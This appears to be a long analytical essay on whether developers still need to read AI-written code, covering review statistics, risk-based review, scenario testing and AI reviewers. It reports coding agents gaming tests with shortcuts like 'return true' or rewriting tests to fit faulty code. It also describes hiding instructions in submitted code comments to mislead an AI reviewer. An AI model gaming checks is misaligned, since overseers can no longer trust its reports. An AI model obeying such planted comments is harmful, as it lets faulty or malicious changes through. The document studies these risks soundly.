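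Much of Collina's argument is about responsibility. Collina's name is on the code, and no longer reviewing it would mean no longer being responsible for it. Collina has also shipped contributions without fully understanding them, and says the bugs were harder to fix each time. Collina worries that "I didn't review it, the AI wrote it" will become an acceptable excuse.

Collina rejects the fifth premise outright but agrees with the second, that review now limits how much anyone can ship, and thinks it should. If people can't read everything an agent could write, they can merge less of it. Ronacher's *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of Pi, a coding agent whose maintainers automatically close pull requests from people they don't yet trust. The second premise is a reason to leave code unread only if the volume has to keep growing. A shop could choose to add two features this month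 instead of sixteen.

It is less clear whether reading catches enough to justify that effort. Willison considers it only one way to verify a change, and says it was never the most effective. Collina, moreover, is an expert who has spent years judging strangers' code, and he reviews projects he knows well. A developer at the shop who read the whole refund feature could notice that the retry loop lacks a reference number, but only if they knew to ask what happens when the first request has already gone through.

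Böckeler takes a milder position, that how much attention developers pay to the code should depend on risk. She considers the probability that something will go wrong, its impact, and its detectability, or how likely the team is to catch it. When impact is high and detectability is low, she still cares about the code. She suggests that developers imagine being on call and ask when they would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. Her own minimum is to stay on top of the test code.

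Her three factors might sort the shop's refund feature like this:

| Part of the feature | Impact | Probability of a fault | Detectability | What a person would read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a missing reply | High, since the shop loses money | Moderate | Low, since it shows only when a reply is lost | The code and its tests |
| Cache key for the refund page | High, since it can expose private data | Moderate | Low, since it takes two customers to show it | The code and its tests |
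| Sorting refunds by date | Usually low | Low | High | The tests |
| Wording of the refund email | Usually low | Moderate | High | One sample email |

The ratings are debatable, but the retry loop and the cache key rank highest, although both normally count as implementation. Böckeler accepts that people can't read everything and chooses what to read without relying on the first premise. The weakness of her approach is that somebody has to estimate the risk before reading the code, and can easily underestimate how hard a fault is to detect.

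A team can also raise detectability. In a keynote at *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*, Böckeler (2026) recommends turning conventions into automatic checks, such as one that fails if a module imports something it shouldn't. The shop could use such a check to stop the refund page from contacting the payment company directly. Böckeler saw the need for this in a fairly new AI-written codebase, where a modest change touched 41 files. Import checks are much better at catching that sort of structural decay than at catching a missing reference number.

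### Controlling goals and checks

StrongDM sells software that manages who may use which of a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team. Under the team's rules, as stated in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people must not write or review code. They specify what the system should do and the constraints it must respect, and agents write and check the code until it meets those requirements. McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, calls this a software factory.

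The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function return "yes" for every input. If the shop's only test checked that a customer could claim a refund after five days, that function would pass, but it would also approve a claim after five years. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

StrongDM responded by writing "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeping them outside the codebase. Another language model judges the outcome. The team then calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. Agents built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

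Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to an expensive but effective outside testing team. This method could well catch some faults better than a human reader. For example, the shop could build an imitation payment company that loses one reply in ten, run 10,000 refunds and count the double payments. The test would almost certainly expose the retry loop behind them, which a tired reviewer might miss.

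But someone has to think of including a scenario in which the replies are lost. The satisfaction score is also an average, so 99.6% could mean that four customers in a thousand got a clumsy message or that four received double refunds. And if the agent receives the failures after every round, it can gradually fit its code to those particular hidden scenarios.

This approach depends almost entirely on the third premise. The team doesn't need a line between architecture and implementation, because people read neither, and nobody needs to understand the code unless the checks fail. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, which raises a difficulty for the fifth premise.

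HumanLayer tried the same thing in the same month, July 2025, and gave it up. Horthy describes a bug that could not be reproduced or fixed with better prompts, so an engineer had to investigate code that nobody had read for months while users waited. He blames training, which typically rewards a model when the tests pass, although a bad structure may not cause problems until somebody tries to change it months later. Horthy admits that current benchmarks can't prove this. HumanLayer's trial also came before the models of November 2025, which Willison says are markedly more reliable, though StrongDM's team started with the same generation of models as HumanLayer and persisted.

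McCarthy gives no figures for faults in released software, so there is little to compare with HumanLayer's experience. The approach seems safest where failures show up early and do little damage. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security-critical program that analyses commands. Stannard doesn't read its code, but runs each trial version on another of Stannard's own projects and looks for commands the program wrongly approved. Regressions do occur, and a day or two of work is enough to find new patterns in them. The shop, by contrast, would discover many of its failures only after they had affected customers' bank accounts.

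Cost may be less of an obstacle than it first appeared. McCarthy suggested spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison put that at about $20,000 a month and thought such a high cost would make the method much less interesting. Stack's company spends about $3,000 a month for all five people.

### Building first and redesigning later

In a remark published in August 2026, Clinton said that quick prototypes make detailed architectural review less critical. The remark was about security reviews at Anthropic, where a team submits a design document and Claude looks for likely vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. If Claude rates the launch's risk as low enough, the team may approve its own project. Clinton explains that these reviews began when finding a problem before coding could save months of redevelopment. Early review saves less time when teams can build prototypes quickly.

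A more general view goes further than Clinton did and holds that a team needn't worry much about getting the architecture right, because it can rebuild whatever turns out wrong. A good argument for this is that a design review may take more time than it saves. Suppose a review takes three days of people's time and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a serious mistake. If the mistake would take 90 days to correct later, the review saves nine days on average and is worthwhile. If an agent can correct it in two days, the review saves only a fifth of a day on average, which doesn't justify the three days spent on it. A prototype can also be more informative than a document. Cherny and Gustavsson report in *Q&A* that anyone at Spotify with an idea can have a working prototype in an hour or two. The shop's staff would probably notice a bad postage policy faster by trying the refund page than by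 reading about it.

Under this view, the first premise still holds, but fewer decisions count as architecture, because one that is easy to reverse no longer qualifies. The view also challenges the assumption that a developer's attention does the most good when spent on architecture. But the calculation changes when most of the work of fixing a mistake lies outside the code. If correcting the design means 60 days of tracing and repairing customers' records, the three-day review saves six days on average, even if an agent rewrites all the code instantly.

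Stored data is the clearest case. Suppose the refund feature only lowers the total on the order, so that a £40 order with a £20 refund becomes a £20 order. The page looks right and the sums balance. A year later, the shop wants to know how much it refunded and why, but it never kept that information. Even if an agent writes a better version in minutes, it can't recover that year's refund records.

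A public interface, through which other companies' programs use the system, is hard to change for a different reason. The shop's agents can change the shop's code, but they can't make every other company update its programs at the same time. Suppose the shop lets its suppliers' accounting programs read refund amounts, and sends 40 to mean £40. If it later switches to pence and sends 4000, any supplier that hasn't updated its program will record a refund of £4,000.

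Rebuilding quickly also depends on earlier architectural decisions. In *Coherence at Claude Code speed*, McBee (2026) describes rewriting a project's whole back end in one evening, which was possible because the boundaries between its parts were right. If drift had already spread calls to the payment company through the shop's code, replacing the refund system would take much longer. A prototype that works in the afternoon provides little evidence about the problems Horthy describes appearing months later, because nobody has yet tried to change it.

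For refunds, a developer could reasonably skip the long design meeting, have an agent build three versions in a morning, and let the staff try them on invented orders. But before customers use any of them, a person should decide what the shop records about each refund and what behavior other companies' programs can rely on.

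## How human review changes as the volume of code grows

The second premise of the case for delegating implementation is that people cannot read all the code well. Agents do produce more code, but that doesn't establish how reviewers respond to it. They might skip review, review less thoroughly, or become more lenient. Suppose an agent submits the shop's refund function, including the retry loop that can pay a customer twice. If review is skipped, nobody opens the pull request before it merges. If it is less thorough, a colleague skims the code and misses the loop. If it is more lenient, the colleague sees that the loop has no reference number but approves it anyway, although a year ago they would have asked for a fix.

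Researchers need different measurements to detect missing, thin and lenient reviews, even though the customer gets £80 instead of £40 in all three cases. The share of pull requests that people review shows how often review is missing. Comments give a rough idea of how thin reviews are, and approval rates give a rough idea of how lenient they are. Some of the disagreement between studies comes from treating these three problems as one.

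### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. (Hao He also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.)

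The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached roughly one and a half times its original level as they used it more. The rest of the doubling happened in early 2026 for all developers at once, so its cause is less clear.

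The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. So developers mostly weren't meeting the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, which would have made each piece quicker to review.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one comment written by a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, though this doesn't measure how much those reviews catch.

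The percentages make it look as though people did less reviewing. Applying them to the growth in volume gives a different picture. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the firm had about 310 at the end of the study:

| What a person did | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
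| Total | 100 | 310 |

These figures are rough, and silent approvals are calculated as the remainder. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so each reviewer commented about as much as before. This fits the individual records He and colleagues examined, in which the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra pull requests were approved silently or received no human review, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

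A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read the code. Most changes at Google also received no comments, though they were smaller and written by people.

The firm did not get faster at reviewing code. Among pull requests that got a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the volume rose, 114 hours at the worst point, and still about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered, mainly because more of them were merged without waiting for review. Late in the study, the firm began to let automated review approve some changes.

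So part of the fall in human review came from the firm's policy rather than from tired people giving up. The review figures also come from a single company over time, with no similar company for comparison. Review declined when code volume tripled at this firm, which had bought AI tools without any spending limit, but that doesn't mean it has to decline whenever volume grows.

### How much more there is to read

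The growth in the number of pull requests understates the growth in code to review, because pull requests also got longer. The number per reviewer doubled and the median length rose from 35 lines to 61, so there are roughly 3.5 times as many lines per reviewer. A reviewer who used to have 20 pull requests of 35 lines, or 700 lines, would now have 40 of 61 lines, or 2,440.

Multiplying medians like this gives only a rough indication of the total number of lines, because the total depends on the mean, and the median doesn't reflect how long the longest pull requests are. For example, if five pull requests have 5, 20, 35, 100 and 1,000 lines, and only the middle one grows, to 61 lines, the median rises by 74% but the total by only 2%.

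The firm's averages suggest a smaller increase. Developers changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026, a 2.4-fold increase, while the number of pull requests per developer about doubled. The mean pull request therefore grew by only about a sixth, and the lines per reviewer grew by a factor of about 2.3. These averages use capped sizes for the largest 1% of pull requests, because a few that consisted of copied or generated files would have distorted the results. Overall, the amount of code per reviewer seems to have grown by a factor of two to four. Reviewers didn't read all of that code, since people never reviewed about a third of the pull requests.

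Meta's figures are similar. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code in each change landed by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to agents. If both figures covered the same changes, each developer would be producing about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta is much larger than the company He and colleagues studied and has its own review tools, so the shortage of reviewers is not just a result of how one firm is managed.

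### Why steady revert rates prove little

At the firm with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier merged ones) fell slightly, and it did not rise among developers who adopted AI. Reverts should become more common if weaker review lets more faults through.

He and his colleagues also looked at later bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request than after merging another one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were probably busier overall. The researchers take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

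A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing the fault. The double refund would not lead to a revert. It appears only when the payment company's reply goes missing, so the shop might not hear of it for months, and it would then be hard to trace to one change. By then customers would be relying on refunds, so a developer would add the reference number and leave the rest of the feature in place. Coding agents might even lower revert rates by making repairs quicker. Adams and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures at Meta, where developers may fix a fault without anyone recording an incident, and may revert a harmless change as a precaution.

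The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays steady. If developers revert 2% of 1,000 pull requests, that is 20 reverts. At 3,100 pull requests, the same rate produces 62, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the percentage. Developers at the firm reverted about 1.4 times as often as before, but their total output rose faster.

Finally, nobody reverts a change because it will make the code harder to alter next year. If an agent writes the 30-day refund rule a second time in another module, the code still works, so there is no reason to revert it. If reviewers had stopped looking at a third of the changes and disaster had followed, the revert rate would probably have risen, so the flat rate is some evidence against that. But it is weak evidence about rare or slow failures, which careful reading is supposed to prevent.

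### Whether reviewers skip AI-written changes in particular

A natural suspicion is that people wave through whatever an agent wrote while still reading their colleagues' work. The evidence is mostly against this.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether developers understand what they have built. They support this with an analysis of 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The review rate stayed at about 80% where they found no trace of AI, and was typically about eight points lower where they did.

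But weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors removes the gap. In June 2026, for example, people had reviewed 71.2% of AI pull requests and 78.8% of the others when every pull request counted equally. With contributor weighting, the figures were 78.1% and 78.2%.

For example, suppose one repository has two contributors, who merge 900 AI pull requests and 100 others and review 60% of each kind. A second repository has 18 contributors, who merge 100 AI pull requests and 900 others and review 80% of each kind. If we pool the pull requests, people reviewed 62% of the AI ones and 78% of the rest, because most of the AI ones came from the team that reviews less. If we instead weight each team's rates by its number of contributors, both rates are 78%. So the original gap probably has more to do with where AI pull requests come from than with how a given team treats them.

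Two other datasets show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular GitHub repositories, and its counts imply that people reviewed only about 16% of them. In the repositories that allowed a comparison with human authors, however, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-authored ones. At the firm in the doubling study, review became scarcer for all changes. After adjusting for size, an AI-authored pull request there was no less likely to get a human review than another one by the same author in the same month.

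Bodkin and colleagues did find one group whose pull requests people review much less. These "fleet operators" are 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, presumably with a lot of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and only about 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Part of the decline came from newer repositories entering the data. Among repositories active throughout, the rate was nearer 40%. The researchers didn't check whether AI wrote these changes, and many may have been trivial. Still, a very large output seems to be a better sign than AI involvement that nobody is reading the code.

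(The AI label in this data is also incomplete. The researchers could trace AI in 17% of pull requests by the end, and many tools leave no trace, so some of the "other" pull requests surely contain AI-written code. That would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.)

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human authors. Both trends are probably real. The likely explanation is that early adopters in open source merged experiments unchecked until their projects applied the normal rules, whereas the firm started with nearly universal review and then ran short of reviewers.

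The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-authored pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. There is good reason not to count them, because a developer who forgot to mention lost replies when requesting the refund feature is likely to forget them again when checking it.

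### Habituation or justified trust

It is harder to show that reviewers have become more lenient, because approvals also rise when the code gets better. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for growing leniency in 11,429 reviews written by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects.

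The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. The approval rates are low because a reviewer on GitHub can also request changes or just comment. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the two extremes. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

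Habituation is a decline in scrutiny that comes from repeating the same kind of approval. Someone who has approved forty harmless pull requests may barely look at the next one. The main alternative explanation is justified trust, in which reviewers spend less effort because they have learned that an agent's code is usually right. A growing backlog might also contribute, as the median time between a pull request opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

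Yu and colleagues favour habituation over growing trust as the explanation for rising approval rates. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more while still inspecting the code as closely.

I don't think the comments are such strong evidence, because they record objections and questions, not how closely the reviewer read the code. A careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments. The approval and comment measures also overlap. Only 5.6 points of the rise in approvals correspond to fewer requests for changes, and the other 8.9 to fewer reviews that ended in just a comment. When a reviewer approves instead of commenting, approvals go up and comments tend to go down, whatever the reason.

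Some of their other checks are more persuasive. The size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, so the later ones weren't just shorter. Reviewers didn't become easier on everybody, either. In January 2025 they approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved agents' about ten percentage points more often than people's. Approval also followed the number of agent reviews a person had done more closely than the date. If agents had only been improving month by month, the date should have mattered more.

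That last check would be stronger with more reviews per person. The median reviewer did 17, and experience increases over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience can also improve the code itself, because a maintainer who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks it handles well and how to describe them. Approvals would then rise with experience only for agent-written code, and they would rise because the code was better.

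The study did not measure code quality, as its authors acknowledge. If they knew how many of the approved changes were faulty, early and late, they could tell the explanations apart. Habituation clearly does occur in a quicker kind of approval where the right answer was known. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation probably affects code reviewers too, but the size of the effect among them is unknown.

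Reviewers can also be right to trust an agent on average and still approve a bad change. If 49 of an agent's 50 pull requests are fine, a reviewer who expects the next one to be fine is usually right, and may miss the retry loop for that reason. A good record on one kind of change is also poor evidence about another, so a reviewer can infer little about an agent's payment code from a hundred correct sorting functions. Willison had a similar worry about no longer reading every line, because he had come to trust the agents through their work on routine jobs.

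Developers sound more cautious when they describe their own views. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests. This fits the approval data, in which agents also started at a disadvantage. Developers may report their first impression sincerely and still relax after several months.

### Why the comment counts conflict

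Comments are the usual measure of how thin a review is, and the studies seem to disagree about them:

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 against early 2024 | 54% lower without detected AI, 64% lower with it |
| Yu and colleagues | Comments per review, as reviewers gain experience with agents | 22% lower |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Discussion of agents' pull requests against people's | Lower, both in total and per line |
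| He and colleagues | AI-authored pull requests against others of the same size, by the same author in the same month | About 9% more comments |

Much of the difference comes from counting comments per line rather than per pull request. The monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI had 366 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024, and 603 lines and 1.10 comments in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, and the longer pull requests account for the rest of the decline per line. AI pull requests in June 2026 received about as many comments as the others, 1.11 on average, but were longer, at 772 lines. Some of those lines were in generated files that nobody would be expected to discuss.

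He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others from the same month, so their result would not show a decline in commenting that affected both groups equally. At the firm, AI-authored changes attracted slightly more comments than other changes from the same month, even as reviewers commented on a shrinking share of all changes.

The content of the comments also matters. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments automatically and found that, in repositories where both agents and people open pull requests, 26% of the comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check. The figure for human-authored pull requests was 1.6%. Some of the additional comments at the firm may therefore come from people operating the agent rather than questioning its code. But an instruction can also be a useful review comment. For example, "Add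 a reference number to the retry" is the best comment anyone could make on the refund feature, while the researchers' category for ordinary human review includes remarks such as "thanks". The doubling study counts a review with one comment as substantive whichever kind of comment it is, so even the 21% may be too high.

Developers' own accounts are the best source on why review is getting thinner. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to label 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of cause and effect from them by hand. The most common complaint is that a heavier load makes people skim. Developers also write that agents' code looks so polished that they check it less carefully, and that it takes longer to understand because no human author can explain the reasons behind it. If they are right, reviewers have more lines to read and each line takes more effort.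 These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and the researchers present their theory as something to test.

### Cannot read, or do not

The evidence shows that people do not read all the code well once agents multiply it. The second premise, that they cannot, is a stronger claim. The median reviewer at the firm left comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the increase, and people can do more than that. The firm's target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for reading them.

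If the amount of code per reviewer grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, the three hours a week that Google developers spend on review would become roughly seven to ten. That is a lot of time, but possible for a developer who no longer types most of the code. The premise is much more convincing at the eightfold growth that Anthropic reports. The quality of review might also fall as the hours increase. Some of the developers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues find reading generated code more draining than writing their own, and say that long stretches of it make them less willing to review it properly.

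Some reviewers protect their time by being choosy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers estimate how much work an AI-authored pull request will take before they read it closely. They resist broad changes that arrive without explanation or testing, and one had stopped reviewing large generated rewrites in a single pass. An open-source maintainer can send such a change back, as Pi's maintainers do automatically with changes from strangers. An employee whose company wants twice as many merged pull requests has less freedom to do so. The second premise therefore depends partly on what a company has chosen to reward, and a company can still choose Collina's alternative of merging less if it accepts the slower pace.

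A shortage of time also doesn't determine which code goes unread. The review figures from He and colleagues don't separate architecture from implementation, so the unreviewed third could have included new database tables as well as the wording of emails. Reviewers short of time may put off whatever is longest or hardest to follow, and some of those changes will be architectural. Keeping their attention on the architecture would take a rule about what they read first.

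## Whether tests and AI reviewers can replace reading the code

By the end of the doubling study, people were not reviewing about a third of the firm's pull requests, while about 84% received an automated AI review. If AI reviewers and tests catch whatever a person would have caught, the firm's customers have lost nothing. The third premise of the case for delegating implementation is that faults in unread code stay contained or something else catches them. The firm's flat revert rate is weak evidence either way, so it is better to look directly at what tests and AI reviewers can do.

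### The case for ending human code review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost than people, and that companies should stop requiring a person to approve most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. Monperrus also thinks having people review agents' code is a dead end, because reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests when a thorough check would take too long. The review then delays the change without giving the company assurance about the code. The growth in silent approvals makes this argument plausible.

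The paper relies on other people's results. Its main evidence of AI's ability is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, on which the best systems went from solving under 2% of the tasks to over 80%. But these systems were given a description of each problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has described, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well AI can review code.

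Monperrus is surely right about style. Automatic formatters have handled layout for years, and agents can also check names and documentation.

Monperrus points out that people aren't very good at finding defects either, and cites a Microsoft paper which concluded that code reviews don't find bugs. A person usually reads the diff, whereas an agent can also read the whole file, its history and all the tests, and it doesn't get tired. This would help with the shop's refunds, because an agent can check what happens when any call to the payment company gets no reply, while a busy colleague may look at one call.

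The same abilities help with security, but AI review also has a new weakness: someone submitting a change can hide instructions in it, such as a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the file, and the reviewing agent may follow them. Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence against this.

The argument is weaker for sharing knowledge. Agents can explain code on demand and update the documentation at every merge, which Monperrus considers more reliable than remarks from a busy colleague. But the early Google employee who introduced review there wanted more than one person to know each piece of code, and agents' explanations don't ensure this because people may never ask for them. Monperrus more or less concedes that agents don't fully serve this purpose by suggesting pair programming and mentoring to replace the lost conversations. Monperrus also lists team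 awareness among the goals of review but makes no separate argument about it.

Monperrus says that people who review individual changes rarely protect the architecture, and that design documents and dedicated reviews do so better. That may be true of most reviewers. But code can break the rules written in design documents from the start, as Ghimire and Damian found.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

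*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI review comments. It covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Another 4–6% passed on knowledge about the project. When people reviewed agents' code, only 17% of their comments were attempts to understand it, perhaps because they expected to learn less by asking.

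A colleague's questions can expose faults that aren't visible in the code. For example, asking what happens if a customer paid with a gift card may reveal that nobody had thought about gift cards.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the code that agents suggested and 56.5% of the code that people suggested. Agents made far more suggestions (88,011 against 25,673), so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. The published rates imply that developers adopted about 5,500 defect fixes suggested by agents and 330 suggested by people. These counts exaggerate the difference because people often describe a bug without supplying replacement code, but agents were clearly finding real faults.

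Developers didn't adopt some 73,000 of the agents' suggestions. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 of these that had drawn a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24%, the developer solved the problem in a different way, so the agent had noticed something useful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models over-criticise correct code when they compare it with written requirements, and that asking them to explain themselves and propose a fix can make this worse. A team that removed the human reviewer would need some other way to reject bad suggestions.

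Agents may not make review better in other respects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as the projects adopted AI reviewers. Reviews that involved agents were often faster, but most ways of combining people and AI showed more signs of a poor process, such as missing descriptions and over-reliance on one reviewer, than human-only review. Neither result is decisive. The study divided waiting time by the size of the change, and agents tended to review larger changes, so they would have looked faster even if the waits were identical. The signs of a poor process did not measure faults in the code.

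Anthropic reports better results from its own review agents, which try to rule out false alarms and rank the remaining issues. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The new comments come from agents, so the increase doesn't mean that people read more. Reviews found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. In one case, the agents flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

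Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though some may have ignored the bad ones. Clinton attributes the rise to 54% to growing confidence in the findings, because agents must now write a proof that each one is valid. For the double refund, the proof could be a short test in which the payment company pays the customer but its reply is lost. If the customer's account ends up with £80, the test shows that the agent is right.

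A review costs $15 to $25 on average. Developers in the doubling study were opening 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing all of them would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer each month, which supports Monperrus's claim about cost.

None of these figures shows how many faults the agents miss. Clinton comes closer, reporting Anthropic's estimate that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. These bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, but about two-thirds would still have reached users. Clinton doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the company made the estimate, and it is easier to design a check for a bug that has already happened.

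### What happens to agents' code after it merges

If unread code contained many faults that reviewers used to catch, it should need more repairs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and followed the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
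|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, in opposite directions. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per line than people's. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, although Claude Code's figure was 9.5%, partly because its changes were large. The agents' pull requests are apparently the same 33,596 that Duma and colleagues examined, of which people had reviewed only about 16%. So agents' code held up about as well as people's, even though few people other than its requesters had looked at it.

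This gives the third premise some support, but the measurements are crude. Kraishan counted a revert when somebody undid a change to the most heavily edited file, and they may have been undoing other work. People may also have given the agents easier tasks. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones are considerably better. Most importantly, the security scan searched for text patterns such as passwords written into the code, and neither the retry loop nor the cache key would match any of them.

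### What a passing test shows

Every test needs a way to decide whether the result is right, which researchers call a test oracle. The difficulty of finding a reliable one is the test-oracle problem. The problem hardly arises for some code. To check that a function has sorted the shop's refunds by date, a test only has to confirm that the dates are in order and no refund is missing.

The rule that customers can get their money back within 30 days is harder. Suppose the shop means 30 days from delivery, but the agent counts from the order. It then writes a test that passes if the code refuses a refund to a customer who ordered on 1 June and claimed on 5 July. The code refuses, so the test passes, but a customer whose parcel arrived on 20 June would be entitled to that refund. Fifty more tests from the same agent wouldn't help, because they would all count from the wrong day. A person who knew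 what the shop intended could spot the mistake in the test as easily as in the code, which is a good argument for Böckeler's minimum of staying on top of the tests.

There is evidence that models repeat their mistakes in this way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for a specification that comes from outside the model, and cites a 2025 paper in which AI-written tests concentrated on the kinds of error that models make and neglected the more varied errors that people make. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues, who found that models write substantially worse tests when their prompt contains faulty code. An agent that has just written the faulty refund function has that code in its prompt when it writes the tests.

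Even if its expected answers are right, a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try, as with StrongDM's scenarios. One remedy is to test a general rule, such as "no customer ever gets back more than they paid". Somebody still has to think of the rule, but a program can then try thousands of random orders, and randomly drop replies, without anyone working out the right answer for each one. Clinton says Anthropic tests rules like "user A can never read user B's data", which would be a suitable test for the cache key.

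### A port with a ready-made standard

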